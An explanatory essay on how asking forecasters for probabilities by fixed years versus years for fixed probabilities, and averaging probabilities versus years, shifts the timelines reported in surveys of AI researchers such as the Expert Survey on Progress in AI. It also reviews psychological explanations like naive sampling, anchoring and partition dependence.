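# Asking for probabilities by given years or years for given probabilities, and how the choice interacts with averaging

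## What are the two ways of asking for a date, and the two ways of averaging the answers?

A person who is unsure when something will happen can give either the probability that it will have happened by a given year or the year by which that probability reaches a given level. Anyone who surveys experts about the future has to choose which of these to ask for, and then combine the answers by averaging either the probabilities or the years. Both choices change the reported date in surveys that ask AI researchers when machines will be able to do all human work, and the form of the question alone has made a difference of 17 years.

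### One forecaster's curve

An imaginary forecaster in 2026 has thought about when people will first land on Mars. A graph of her forecast has years along the bottom and probability, from 0 to 100%, up the side. The height of the curve above each year is the probability she gives to a landing having happened by then. This curve is her cumulative distribution function (CDF). It can rise or stay level but never fall, because a landing that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. Her curve passes through 10% in 2032, 25% in 2036, 50% in 2046, 80% in 2066 and 90% in 2086.

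In the fixed-years format, the surveyor chooses the years and the forecaster reads the probabilities off her curve. For 2036, 2046 and 2066 she answers 25%, 50% and 80%. In the fixed-probabilities format, the surveyor chooses the probabilities and the forecaster reads the years off the curve. For 10%, 50% and 90% she answers 2032, 2046 and 2086. Each of these years is a quantile of her distribution, and the 50% quantile, 2046, is her median date.

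In symbols, let $F(t)$ be the probability that the event has happened by year $t$, and let $Q(p)$ be the first year in which that probability reaches $p$. The fixed-years format collects values of $F$ and the fixed-probabilities format collects values of $Q$. The two are tied together:

$$F(t) \ge p \quad \text{exactly when} \quad Q(p) \le t.$$

To hold that the chance of a landing by 2046 is at least 50% is to hold that the 50% year is 2046 or sooner. So if the forecaster has one settled curve in her head and reads it correctly, the format can't shift her. She gives different numbers in the two formats, but all of them lie on the same line. (There is one awkward case. Someone who gives a one-in-five chance to a landing never happening has a curve that levels off at 80%. She can answer any fixed-years question, but she has no 90% year to report.)

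Whether real people have settled curves is harder to find out. Asking the same person in both formats is a weak test, since she may remember her first answers and make the second set fit. A better test is to split a large number of respondents at random into two groups, one for each format. Apart from chance, the groups should hold the same mix of opinions. So if people have settled curves, the share of the fixed-years group who give 2046 a probability of at least 50% should match the share of the fixed-probabilities group who put their 50% year at 2046 or earlier. If the shares differ by more than chance allows, and in the same direction on question after question, the format is affecting the answers.

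AI researchers fail this test. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 the fixed-years group reached a 50% chance of human-level AI at 34 years and the fixed-probabilities group at 17. It is less clear what to conclude about the researchers' opinions. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the same survey, notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree. "Unstable" seems the better word, because the researchers appear to have had opinions to revise. The date from both formats together moved thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

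### More than one forecaster

A second forecaster expects the Mars landing much later than the first. The table shows the answer each would give in each format, and the plain mean of their two answers in that format.

| Question | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2036 | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Probability by 2046 | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Probability by 2066 | 80% | 30% | 55% |
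| Year for 10% | 2032 | 2046 | 2039 |
| Year for 50% | 2046 | 2086 | 2066 |
| Year for 90% | 2086 | 2146 | 2116 |

Probability averaging takes the mean of the forecasters' probabilities at each year, as in the top half of the table, and joins the results into a pooled curve. Statisticians also call it the linear opinion pool. Another name is vertical averaging, because it works up and down the graph. Quantile averaging takes the mean of the forecasters' years at each probability, as in the bottom half of the table. It is also called horizontal averaging, because it works from side to side.

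The two halves of the table describe the same curve for each forecaster, but different curves for the means. Quantile averaging puts the pooled 50% date at 2066. Probability averaging gives 55% by 2066, so its 50% date is earlier, at about 2062 if straight lines join the points. Each forecaster's curve is the same under both methods, so the four-year difference comes entirely from whether we average the years or the probabilities.

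Median pooling takes the middle value instead of the mean, again at each year or at each probability. Suppose a third forecaster gives 5% by 2046 and names 2120 as her 50% year. The middle value for 2046 is then 10%, and the middle 50% year is 2086. If she had named 2900 instead, the middle year would still be 2086, but the mean year would have jumped from 2084 to 2344. Adamczewski believes, but has not proved, that medians taken vertically and horizontally give the same pooled curve.

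All three rules require a value from every forecaster at every year or every probability. A survey collects only a few points from each person, so before pooling, the analyst usually has to draw a full curve, called the fitted distribution, through or near each person's points.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Much of what is known about these effects in AI forecasting comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The respondents are researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues. They know the technology, but few are practised forecasters, and Grace and colleagues warn against treating the respondents' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

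For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts looked for the email address of everyone who had published in 2022 at five large conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The 2022 wave had drawn only on NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 18,459 working addresses and 2,778 people (15%) who answered at least one question. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 each, which it decided to do after a pilot in which it paid one random group and not another. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods (2025), the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" to avoid attracting people with a particular worry.

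It is debatable how well such a sample represents the whole field. The comparison between formats is more reliable, because AI Impacts assigned the formats at random within the sample, so any peculiarities of the respondents should be equally present in both halves.

The survey asks about human-level performance in two versions. The first concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should consider feasibility, not adoption, and leave out tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. For this version, they should also assume that human science continues without major negative disruption.

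The other version concerns full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, with the same exclusions, and FAOL arrives when this is true of every occupation. Respondents answer more questions before reaching this one. They first estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated. Then they name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated, estimate when that will happen, and finally answer for all occupations.

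The forecast dates for the two milestones have never been close, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017), which covers the first wave, reported a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at all tasks (HLMI) within 45 years and of automating all jobs (FAOL) within 120. In 2023 the dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the dates differ so much, though the missing instruction about scientific disruption and the warm-up questions may each play some part. Because the milestone affects the answers separately from the format, comparisons between formats should use the same milestone.

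In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about FAOL. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of those asked about HLMI gave the number of years until its chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For FAOL the last horizon was 50 years.) AI Impacts kept each respondent to one format throughout the survey to avoid confusing people. The data can therefore show that the two groups differ, but not that any one person's answers in the two formats contradict each other.

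### Why one date carries so much weight

The full result of a survey like this is one or more pooled curves, with individual curves scattered widely around them. Most readers see little more than a sentence of the form "50% by year X". That sentence is short, sounds like a date one could plan around, and makes it easy to compare one wave of the survey with the next.

Adamczewski checked this in 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for human-level performance. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and none gave only the FAOL date. The sample is small and came from the first two pages of a Google Scholar search, but press coverage shows the same pattern. VentureBeat's headline used a 50% chance of AI beating humans at all tasks, though the article also covered FAOL. Adamczewski would prefer to see two points from the curve instead of one. His suggested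 summary, which merges HLMI and FAOL, gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Later citations of the date tend to leave out how it was calculated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the 2023 result as a "median estimate" of a 50% probability of HLMI by 2047. Grace and colleagues fitted distributions to the answers from both formats and averaged the probabilities, and 2047 is where the averaged curve crosses 50%. A reader could easily take "median estimate" to mean that the middle respondent named 2047.

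The latest wave has met with something similar. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the answers of December 2024, lists the HLMI dates from the four waves as 2061, 2059, 2047 and 2042, and tells its readers that respondents had to estimate the year in which the probability reaches 50%. That describes the fixed-probabilities format. In 2023 half of the respondents named no year at all. (The 2059 in that list has since become 2060. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put the change down to small revisions in the code and the data cleaning.)

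Within ESPAI the loss does limited harm, at least from 2022 to 2023. Both waves used both formats and the same pooling rule, so neither choice can explain the move from 2060 to 2047. In comparisons between different surveys, either choice could explain a difference. The thirteen-year move within ESPAI drew wide attention as a sign that researchers had changed their minds about AI, but the gap between the two formats in 2023 was larger, at 17 years. Two surveys that asked the same kind of researchers the same question about HLMI in the same month, one in each format, could report dates more than thirteen years apart even if their respondents held the same views.

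## How far apart are the two formats in surveys of AI researchers?

The 17-year gap comes from one question in one wave of ESPAI. The other waves and questions show a gap in the same direction, and it is already visible in the raw answers, before any curve fitting or averaging. But a separate survey in 2024 used both formats to ask when an AI system will first have subjective experience, and found no significant difference between the dates.

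### Four waves of ESPAI

ESPAI has used both formats since 2016. While preparing the first wave, AI Impacts also tried questions about AI on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. According to *Chance date bias*, AI Impacts' note on the results, both the AI experts and the Mechanical Turk workers consistently gave later dates in the fixed-years format. So the gap is not limited to people who publish on AI. The note's chart of several occupations, FAOL and HLMI shows curves that are "a little flatter" in one format than in the other.

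A flatter curve reaches high probabilities later, but it may reach low ones at the same time or even sooner, so it isn't quite the same as a later curve.

AI Impacts calls its evidence "modest", which seems fair given how few people answered some of the questions in 2016.

| Wave | Respondents | Answers on HLMI | Answers on FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 259 | 97 |
| 2022 | 738 | 461 | 202 |
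| 2023 | 2,778 | 1,714 | 774 |

There were 97 answers on FAOL in 2016. If they were split equally between the two formats, each format had fewer than 50, and chance could explain much of the difference between groups that small. The number left after cleaning would probably be even lower, because the 2016 counts include answers that AI Impacts would have dropped. By 2023 each format had roughly 860 answers on HLMI and 390 on FAOL.

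Grace and colleagues write that the fixed-years format also produced "systematically later" predictions in both earlier waves, but they give the sizes of the difference only for 2023. The repetition across waves is stronger evidence that the format matters than the repetition across questions. Each respondent in 2023 stayed in one format throughout, so a chance split that put more optimists into one group would have shifted the answers to every question. Respondents were split again in each wave, and it is hard to believe that the same imbalance arose by chance all three times.

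Opinion changed enough between 2022 and 2023 to be visible despite the large gap between the formats. The later of the two HLMI dates in 2023 was 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years that Grace and colleagues give for both formats together in 2022. Holding the format constant is the cleanest way to compare two surveys, and they did this for FAOL, where the change between surveys was significant within the fixed-probabilities format (p = .0052).

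The fourth wave almost certainly used both formats too. AI Impacts wrote in its FAQ, after the December 2024 survey but before the results came out, that it has kept all the framings in later waves because early waves showed that answers were sensitive to framing. The results were published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio gives the new 50% dates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. Both are earlier than in 2023, but they are not evidence that the gap between the formats appeared a fourth time, because a single date for each milestone can move earlier whether the gap grows, shrinks or stays the same.

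### The raw answers of 2023

The 17 and 34 years to a 50% chance of HLMI come from fitted and averaged curves, but the raw answers, which Adamczewski published in his reanalysis, also differ between the two formats. The gap for HLMI is therefore not a product of the fitting and averaging. The table gives the median answer to each question, with the 15th and 85th percentiles in brackets, so each range covers the middle 70% of answers.

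| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| *Fixed probabilities* | | |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |
| *Fixed years* | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0% to 50%) | 0% (0% to 10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4% to 75%) | 2% (0% to 30%) |
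| Chance within 40 years | 50% (10% to 95%) | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% (0% to 60%) |

In the HLMI column, at least half of the fixed-probabilities group expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. If the fixed-years group had held the same opinions, at least half of its members would have put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 50% or more. Their median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years.

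The same doubling appears at the low end, where the median respondent reaches a 10% chance after 5 years in one format and 10 in the other. It also appears in the processed dates, at 17 and 34 years. So the fitting and averaging did not produce the gap, and if anything narrowed it a little, from 20 years to 17.

I would not treat the factor of two as exact, because people answer in round numbers. Someone who has 17 or 23 years in mind will often write 20, and hardly anyone gives a probability like 37%.

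The exact ratio could easily be somewhat smaller or larger, but its direction is much harder to explain by rounding, since people round in both formats.

The gap in probability also widens for later dates. Linear interpolation between the fixed-probabilities medians gives a 23% chance of HLMI within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 77% within 40. The fixed-years medians were 10%, 30% and 50%, lower by 13, 20 and 27 percentage points. The 90% date cannot be checked by comparing the formats, because the fixed-years medians reach only 50% by the last year in the question and later values depend on the fitted curves.

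This limit is more serious for FAOL. The only probability that the medians of both formats reach is 10%, after 40 years with fixed probabilities and 50 years with fixed years. This ten-year gap is proportionally much smaller than the one for HLMI. At 50 years, straight lines between the fixed-probabilities medians imply a chance of about 23%, compared with the fixed-years median of 10%. The fixed-years format again gives later forecasts, but we can't tell from the raw medians how far apart the 50% dates are. More than half of the fixed-years group put the chance within 50 years below 50%, so a 50% date for this group depends heavily on how the analyst extends the curves.

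Grace and colleagues explain that the last year in the question differs between the two milestones because an earlier wave used 40 years for HLMI by mistake. They kept it so that the waves would stay comparable. Comparing the gap for HLMI with the gap for FAOL therefore mixes a change of milestone with a small change in the years offered.

Some of the answers are mistakes. In 2023, 196 participants gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for a cumulative distribution, so Grace and colleagues removed those answers. Seven of these participants also gave probabilities that added up to 100%, as if they had divided the event among three separate periods. In the other format, some people wrote a calendar year instead of a number of years, and Grace and colleagues converted 2033, for example, to 10. This kind of cleaning catches only misreadings that produce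 obviously wrong answers. It would miss someone who divided 100% into 20%, 30% and 50%, because those probabilities rise over time.

The disagreement within each format is larger than the gap between them. In the fixed-probabilities group, the middle 70% of answers for when HLMI becomes 50% likely range from 7 to 50 years. Knowing which format a researcher answered in would therefore help little in guessing that researcher's date. The format matters for the group as a whole because it pushes many scattered answers in the same direction.

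### Retail salespeople

Adamczewski's example of the retail salesperson suggests that the gap also exists for familiar jobs, which are less remote and abstract than HLMI and FAOL. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do this job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or an earlier year as the 50% date.

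These numbers are enough to run the test for settled opinions that compares the share of each group who put the chance by a given year at 50% or more. For 2043, that share was at least 85% in the fixed-probabilities group. It was at most 75% in the fixed-years group, because a quarter of those respondents gave a chance of 30% or less. The difference is therefore at least ten points and probably a good deal more, since the median answer was exactly 50% and some respondents above the lowest quarter must have answered between 30% and 50%. Even ten points would be more than three times the standard error if this question had about as many answers as the one on FAOL, so chance is a poor explanation.

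The gap persists at higher probabilities. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 90% probability by 2073, and more than a quarter of the group gave 100%. In the fixed-probabilities group, at least 85% of respondents put the 90% date well before 2073.

### A survey that found no gap

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). In May 2024, they surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. They defined subjective experience as having a first-person point of view on the world, for example with perceptions or feelings of pleasure and pain. As in ESPAI, each respondent forecast the date in one of the two formats. The median answers were as follows.

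| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| *Fixed years* | | |
| Chance that such a system existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| *Fixed probabilities* | | |
| Year for a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year for a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year for a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

To compare the formats, Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and took the date at which the curve reaches 50%. They then used a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the respondents by date and checks whether one group tends to rank later than the other. They found no significant difference between the formats (p = .882). If the format had no effect, random assignment would produce a difference at least this large about 88% of the time.

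A small sample is unlikely to explain this result. In its usual form, the test statistic (W = 154,202) counts the pairs of respondents, one from each format, in which the respondent from one particular format has the later date. Because the p-value is so high, this count must be close to half of all the pairs, which implies around 555 people in each format. With groups of that size, the margin of error on the share of pairs is only three or four percentage points, so the test would miss a general tendency for one format to give later median dates only if that tendency were weak.

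The same arithmetic shows that the test covered researchers and the public together. Splitting the 582 researchers in half would give only 84,681 pairs, far fewer than the reported count. An opposite gap among the public could therefore hide a gap between the formats among researchers. This seems unlikely, because the raw medians show much the same pattern in both groups and Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' median dates (p = .383). Still, the result is weaker evidence about AI researchers than its sample size suggests.

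### Why the two surveys might disagree

The raw answers on subjective experience differ more between formats than the test result might suggest. The median researcher gave a 70% probability by 2100 in the fixed-years format, but named 2100 as the year for 90% in the fixed-probabilities format. The gap is wider among the public, whose answers were 60% by 2100 and 90% by 2075, respectively. At the far end of the distribution, the fixed-years format therefore gives later forecasts, as in ESPAI.

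For the near term, the fixed-years answers imply earlier dates. A straight line between the 10% and 50% dates implies a chance of about 18% by 2034 in both groups, but the fixed-years respondents gave 25% and 30%. Their curve starts above the fixed-probabilities curve and ends below it, so the two must cross. If they cross near 50%, the median dates will show little or no difference, even though the format has changed the rest of the forecast. In the 2023 HLMI answers, the fixed-years medians are lower at all three horizons, and the curves do not cross.

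In the fixed-years format, the date at which the chance reaches 50% depends on how one fills in the years between 2034 and 2100, which Dreksler and colleagues didn't ask about in that format. The researchers' median answers are 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. A straight line between them reaches 50% in about 2071, 21 years later than in the fixed-probabilities format. If instead the yearly chance of the event, given that it hasn't happened yet, stays at the level implied by the answers for 2024 and 2034, the 50% date is about 2049 and the gap vanishes. That curve would have to flatten sharply afterwards to pass through 70% in 2100, but both curves fit the three medians. The test used individual curves rather than these group medians, but the same problem arises for anyone whose 50% date falls between 2034 and 2100. With only three answers per person, one can't tell whether the fitting hid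 a gap or correctly showed that there was none.

ESPAI is in a better position here, at least for HLMI, because its fixed-years medians reach 50% at 40 years, which is one of the years respondents were asked about. The choice of statistical test probably matters less. Even without any fitting, the share of people past 50% in the retail answers differs by at least ten points between the two formats, and a rank test would very likely detect that difference too.

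Respondents to the survey on subjective experience could not choose "never" in the fixed-probabilities format, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the dates in that format too early and less reliable. In a separate question, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience, and the median member of the public gave 25%. Anyone who gives "never" a chance of 25% or more has no year by which the chance of subjective experience reaches 90%, so at least half of the public had no correct answer when asked for that year. Much of the difference between the formats at 2100 could come from people who had to name a year that did not match their beliefs.

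ESPAI respondents typed their answers into text fields, and some wrote "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years. A median treats that like any other late answer, so respondents could answer "never" without distorting the medians, though some may not have thought of doing so. But the lack of a "never" option can't explain why the subjective-experience survey found a smaller gap than ESPAI, because it should make the fixed-probabilities dates earlier and so widen the gap.

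The remaining possible explanations are the event and the years offered, and the two surveys differ in both. Every ESPAI milestone concerns what machines will be able to do, whereas Dreksler and colleagues asked about subjective experience, which some respondents thought might already have occurred and others thought never would. ESPAI also offered horizons of 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years, while Dreksler and colleagues offered the present, ten years ahead and the end of the century. Either difference could matter, and comparing the two surveys can't separate their effects. A fairly inexpensive experiment could, by asking AI researchers about HLMI with the years 2034 and 2100 in place of ESPAI's horizons. If the gap at the median disappeared, the years would be responsible. If it stayed at around a factor of two, the event would be the more likely explanation.

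## Why do the formats give different dates, and which is more accurate?

HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can check which half of the 2023 sample predicted its date more accurately. Psychologists have instead compared the two formats on quantities whose true values they could look up. Asking for probabilities did better in most of these experiments, because people who name the values themselves tend to give ranges that are much too narrow. But narrow ranges alone would not make one format's dates consistently later, and none of the other explanations fits all the AI data either.

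### Experiments with known answers

The quantity in these experiments is rarely a date, but the same two formats apply. For example, an experimenter can name a population and ask for the probability that Burma has no more people than that, which corresponds to the fixed-years format, or name a probability and ask for the matching population, which corresponds to the fixed-probabilities format.

*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) is the closest match to the survey questions. Participants made a series of comparisons with a probability wheel, a disc on which the size of a coloured sector represents a probability. In one method, the probability stayed fixed while the value of the quantity changed until the two seemed equally likely. In the other, the value stayed fixed and the probability changed. Fixing the value had a slight but consistent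 advantage. It gave more accurate and more precise quantiles, and fewer sets of answers in which the probability fell where it should have risen. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

Both methods asked for points on a cumulative curve, as ESPAI does, so this result applies to the surveys better than most. But the advantage was slight, and narrowing down an answer through repeated comparisons is quite different from typing three numbers into a form.

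Experiments on intervals have found much larger differences. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) used the populations of 188 countries. Twenty students each produced 120 intervals, such as the smallest range that they were 75% sure contained the population of Burma. Another twenty students then estimated the probability that the true population lay inside each of those intervals.

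People are overconfident here if their stated confidence is higher than the share of intervals that contain the true value. The students who produced the intervals were significantly more overconfident than the students who judged them (p = .004), though the judges still overestimated their accuracy by about ten percentage points. When the judges then produced their own intervals for the same countries, they became more overconfident (p = .002), so the result can't be explained by one group having more careful people.

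In the two experiments of *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), Winman, Hansson and Juslin also found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that a given interval contained the answer, instead of producing the interval themselves. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards had already reported an advantage for fixed values in 1978. Overconfidence also affects estimates of dates. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Soll and Klayman asked, among other things, for the year of the first hot-air balloon flight, and the right answers fell inside people's intervals much less often than their stated confidence implied.

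Haran notes in a dissertation on overly narrow intervals that intervals given with 90% confidence typically contain the right answer only about half the time. Haran's remedy is to divide the entire range of possible values into intervals in advance and ask for the probability of each, which reduces the excess precision and sometimes removes it. This method is close to the fixed-years format, except that respondents also see the last interval, which in a survey about AI would be "later than 40 years from now, or never".

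None of this settles which format gives better dates, because an interval has two ends and a date forecast has one. Someone who is 90% sure that people will land on Mars between 2040 and 2050 has probably named too narrow a range, but we can't infer from that whether the landing is more likely to come before 2040 or after 2050. Earlier research also mixed the two kinds of question. As Hansson and colleagues point out, previous studies had compared probabilities for one side of a value with two-ended intervals. Their own experiment avoided this by using intervals in both conditions. Abbas and colleagues used one-sided questions in both, which is the comparison the AI surveys need.

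In one study, the advantage disappeared. In 2007, Budescu and Du showed 63 accounting students a year of prices for 40 unnamed stocks and asked about the prices three months into the following year. The students gave 50%, 70% and 90% intervals for each stock, and also the probability that its price would exceed $20. Overall, the intervals were no worse calibrated than the probabilities. The 50% intervals were too wide, the 70% intervals were about right, and the 90% intervals were too narrow. The result deserves some weight because the students made forecasts instead of answering general-knowledge questions, and the same people answered in both formats. It suggests that the fixed-probabilities format worsens calibration mainly at extreme probabilities such as 10% and 90%.

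The distinction between a forecast's width and its position may also explain two statements about ESPAI that seem to conflict. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote that the forecasting literature had already documented differences between the two formats. AI Impacts, whose researchers were among the paper's authors, writes that fixed years produce later dates and that it has "not seen this bias elsewhere". Both statements can be true if the earlier literature mostly found that one format makes forecasts narrower, while ESPAI found that the same format also makes them earlier.

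### Too few examples in mind

Hansson and colleagues explain the narrow intervals with a naive sampling model. Suppose a person who doesn't know the population of Burma remembers the populations of four other Asian countries. To judge a given interval, she works out what share of the four fall inside it. To produce a 50% interval, she names the range that covers the middle half of the four. She is naive in that she treats the four as if they had the same spread as all Asian countries.

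This hardly matters when she judges an interval, because the share of a small random sample that falls inside a given range is correct on average. But it matters a great deal when she produces an interval, because four countries will usually include neither the largest nor the smallest in Asia, so their spread is too small. Their centre is also likely to be wrong. In the calculations of Hansson and colleagues, a 50% interval based on four examples contains the true value only 39% of the time because of the small spread, and 34% once the misplaced centre is included. With three examples, a simulated person's 100% intervals contained the true value only about half the time.

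The model predicted almost no overconfidence when people judge intervals, but the students in the experiment were overconfident by ten points. Hansson and colleagues suggest that the students who judged the intervals and those who produced them may have remembered many of the same countries. If everyone thinks of China, India and Japan, the judges' examples will tend to support the other students' intervals. This is plausible, but it gives the model some more freedom to fit the results.

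More knowledge may not fix the problem. In *Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2004) taught two groups of 13 people the invented incomes of 136 companies, going through the list twice with one group and four times with the other. The extra training improved people's best guesses but not the calibration of their intervals, and a model that assumes people draw on five remembered examples fitted both groups best. The researchers think this is because working memory limits how many examples a person can use at once. With 13 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in calibration, and the model also failed to predict that the two groups' intervals would differ in width. If Hansson and colleagues are right, though, AI researchers would be prone to the same error despite knowing the field well.

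The fullest statement of the theory is *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007), by Juslin, Winman and Hansson. *The samplr package*, software for simulating human judgement, still follows the theory in producing intervals from a fixed number of mental samples.

The model can also be applied to dates. If a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely to happen at any time between 2030 and 2130, her 10%, 50% and 90% years should be 2040, 2080 and 2120. But if she can think of only five possible dates, drawn at random from that century, they will fall on average at about 2047, 2063, 2080, 2097 and 2113. If she reads her quantiles off these five dates, using the interpolation rule from Hansson and colleagues' simulation, she will on average name 2053, 2080 and 2107. Her 10% year is then 13 years too late, her 90% year is 13 years too early, and her 50% year is correct.

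In the fixed-years format, she would give the share of her five dates that fall before the given year. For 2040, that share averages 10%, as it should. So across many such forecasters, the fixed-probabilities format yields a steeper curve than the fixed-years format, and the two curves cross at the 50% date. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* reviews earlier work and reports the same pattern in real answers, with people placing extreme quantiles too close to the centre.

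The answers Dreksler and colleagues collected on subjective experience in AI systems cross in roughly this way, but the 2023 answers on HLMI do not. In the HLMI answers, the fixed-probabilities group gave an earlier date for a 10% chance than the fixed-years group, whereas this pattern would have required a later one.

The model's shares are correct only as averages, and these figures are medians, but that difference is not enough to explain the low fixed-years answers. A person with five dates in mind can answer only 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. If the underlying chance is 10%, most people will have thought of no date that early, so the median answer will be 0%. But with five dates, the year that a typical person names for 10% is one by which the underlying chance is already above 20%. For HLMI that year was 5 years away, so the chance within 10 years should be higher still, and the median fixed-years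 answer should be at least 20%, but it was 10%.

So naive sampling may well be making the fixed-probabilities forecasts of HLMI too narrow, but something else must be moving the whole curve. It is also unclear what forecasters would be sampling. People remember the populations of many countries, but they have no earlier arrivals of HLMI to remember. They might think of past technologies, or of dates that colleagues have mentioned, but a theory about memory for known facts would need extra assumptions to cover either.

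### Numbers in the question

People's estimates often move towards a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The formats present different numbers, so anchoring is an obvious possible explanation for the different dates.

In the fixed-years format, the years would act as anchors. A respondent who is asked about 10, 20 and 50 years from now may assume these are the sensible years to consider, and adjust her probabilities so that the event falls among them. This would make her forecasts later for events she expects within a year or two, and earlier for events she expects in the distant future.

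FAOL is a good test of whether the named years pulled forecasts towards them, because the median 50% date in the fixed-probabilities format was 70 years away, well beyond the last year that the fixed-years group saw. Such a pull should have made the fixed-years group's dates earlier, but they were later. Anchoring on the years may still contribute to the gap for milestones that people expect soon, but it can't explain why the gap has the same direction for FAOL.

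A survey could also measure this pull by changing the years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, asked for the chance of various milestones within 1, 5 and 10 years, so ten years was its last horizon, whereas it is the first in ESPAI. A higher ten-year probability in *Forecasting AI Progress* would fit the idea that people take the last horizon as a sign of when the event is due. But *Forecasting AI Progress* also asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", while ESPAI asks when a well-funded lab could achieve it within a year if it tried. A convincing test would have to vary the years at random within a single survey.

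Respondents may also anchor on their own earlier answers, adjusting too little from each one to the next. Both surveys list the lowest probability and the nearest year first. In the fixed-probabilities format, people start with a small number of years for the 10% chance, so adjusting too little makes their years for higher probabilities too early. In the fixed-years format, they start with a small probability for the nearest year, so adjusting too little keeps their probabilities for later years too low, which makes their dates too late. Anchoring would therefore produce earlier dates in the fixed-probabilities format, as ESPAI found. It would explain the gap at 10% as well only if people start from zero, meaning the present day in the fixed-probabilities format and no chance in the fixed-years format.

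This idea fits the HLMI answers better than anchoring on the years does, but it is a conjecture. It doesn't easily explain the answers on subjective experience, where the fixed-years respondents started with a 1% or 5% chance by 2024 and then gave higher chances for 2034 than the other format implies. Reversing the order of the questions would be a simple test. If people start from zero and adjust too little, putting the 90% question and the most distant year first should shrink the gap.

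Answers may also cluster at 50%, because people sometimes say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. Dreksler and colleagues also asked researchers and the public to predict each group's answers about subjective experience. In the fixed-years format, the median prediction was 50% in three of the four cases and 40% in the fourth. But in the HLMI question, a pull towards 50% would have raised the answers for 10 and 20 years, so it doesn't explain why they were lower than the other format implies.

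### Dividing the future into periods

Three horizons divide the future into four periods, which for HLMI are the next 10 years, the 10 years after that, the following 20 years, and everything later, including never. People who are unsure how to divide 100% among several categories tend to give each a similar share, so their answers depend on where the surveyor draws the boundaries, an effect called partition dependence.

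An even division would give HLMI a 25% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 75% within 40. By coincidence, straight lines drawn between the fixed-probabilities medians give almost the same chances (23%, 50% and 77%). If the fixed-years group had held the same opinions and also leaned towards an even division, its answers would hardly have moved, but they were much lower. For FAOL, an even division would have raised the fixed-years answers far above the medians of 0%, 2% and 10% and made the dates earlier, whereas the fixed-years format gave later dates.

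Partition dependence fits the answers about subjective experience better. An even division of probability gives 25% by 2024, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2100. If respondents leaned towards these values, their answers would be higher for 2034 and lower for 2100 than in the fixed-probabilities format, and the data show both differences. But naive sampling predicts both differences too, so we can't tell from these answers which explanation is right.

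A simpler mistake would produce later dates. Some respondents may have given the chance that HLMI arrives during each period instead of by its end, and data cleaning doesn't catch this when the numbers happen to rise. Someone who answers 20%, 30% and 40% in this way believes there is a 90% chance of HLMI within 40 years, but an analyst will record 40%.

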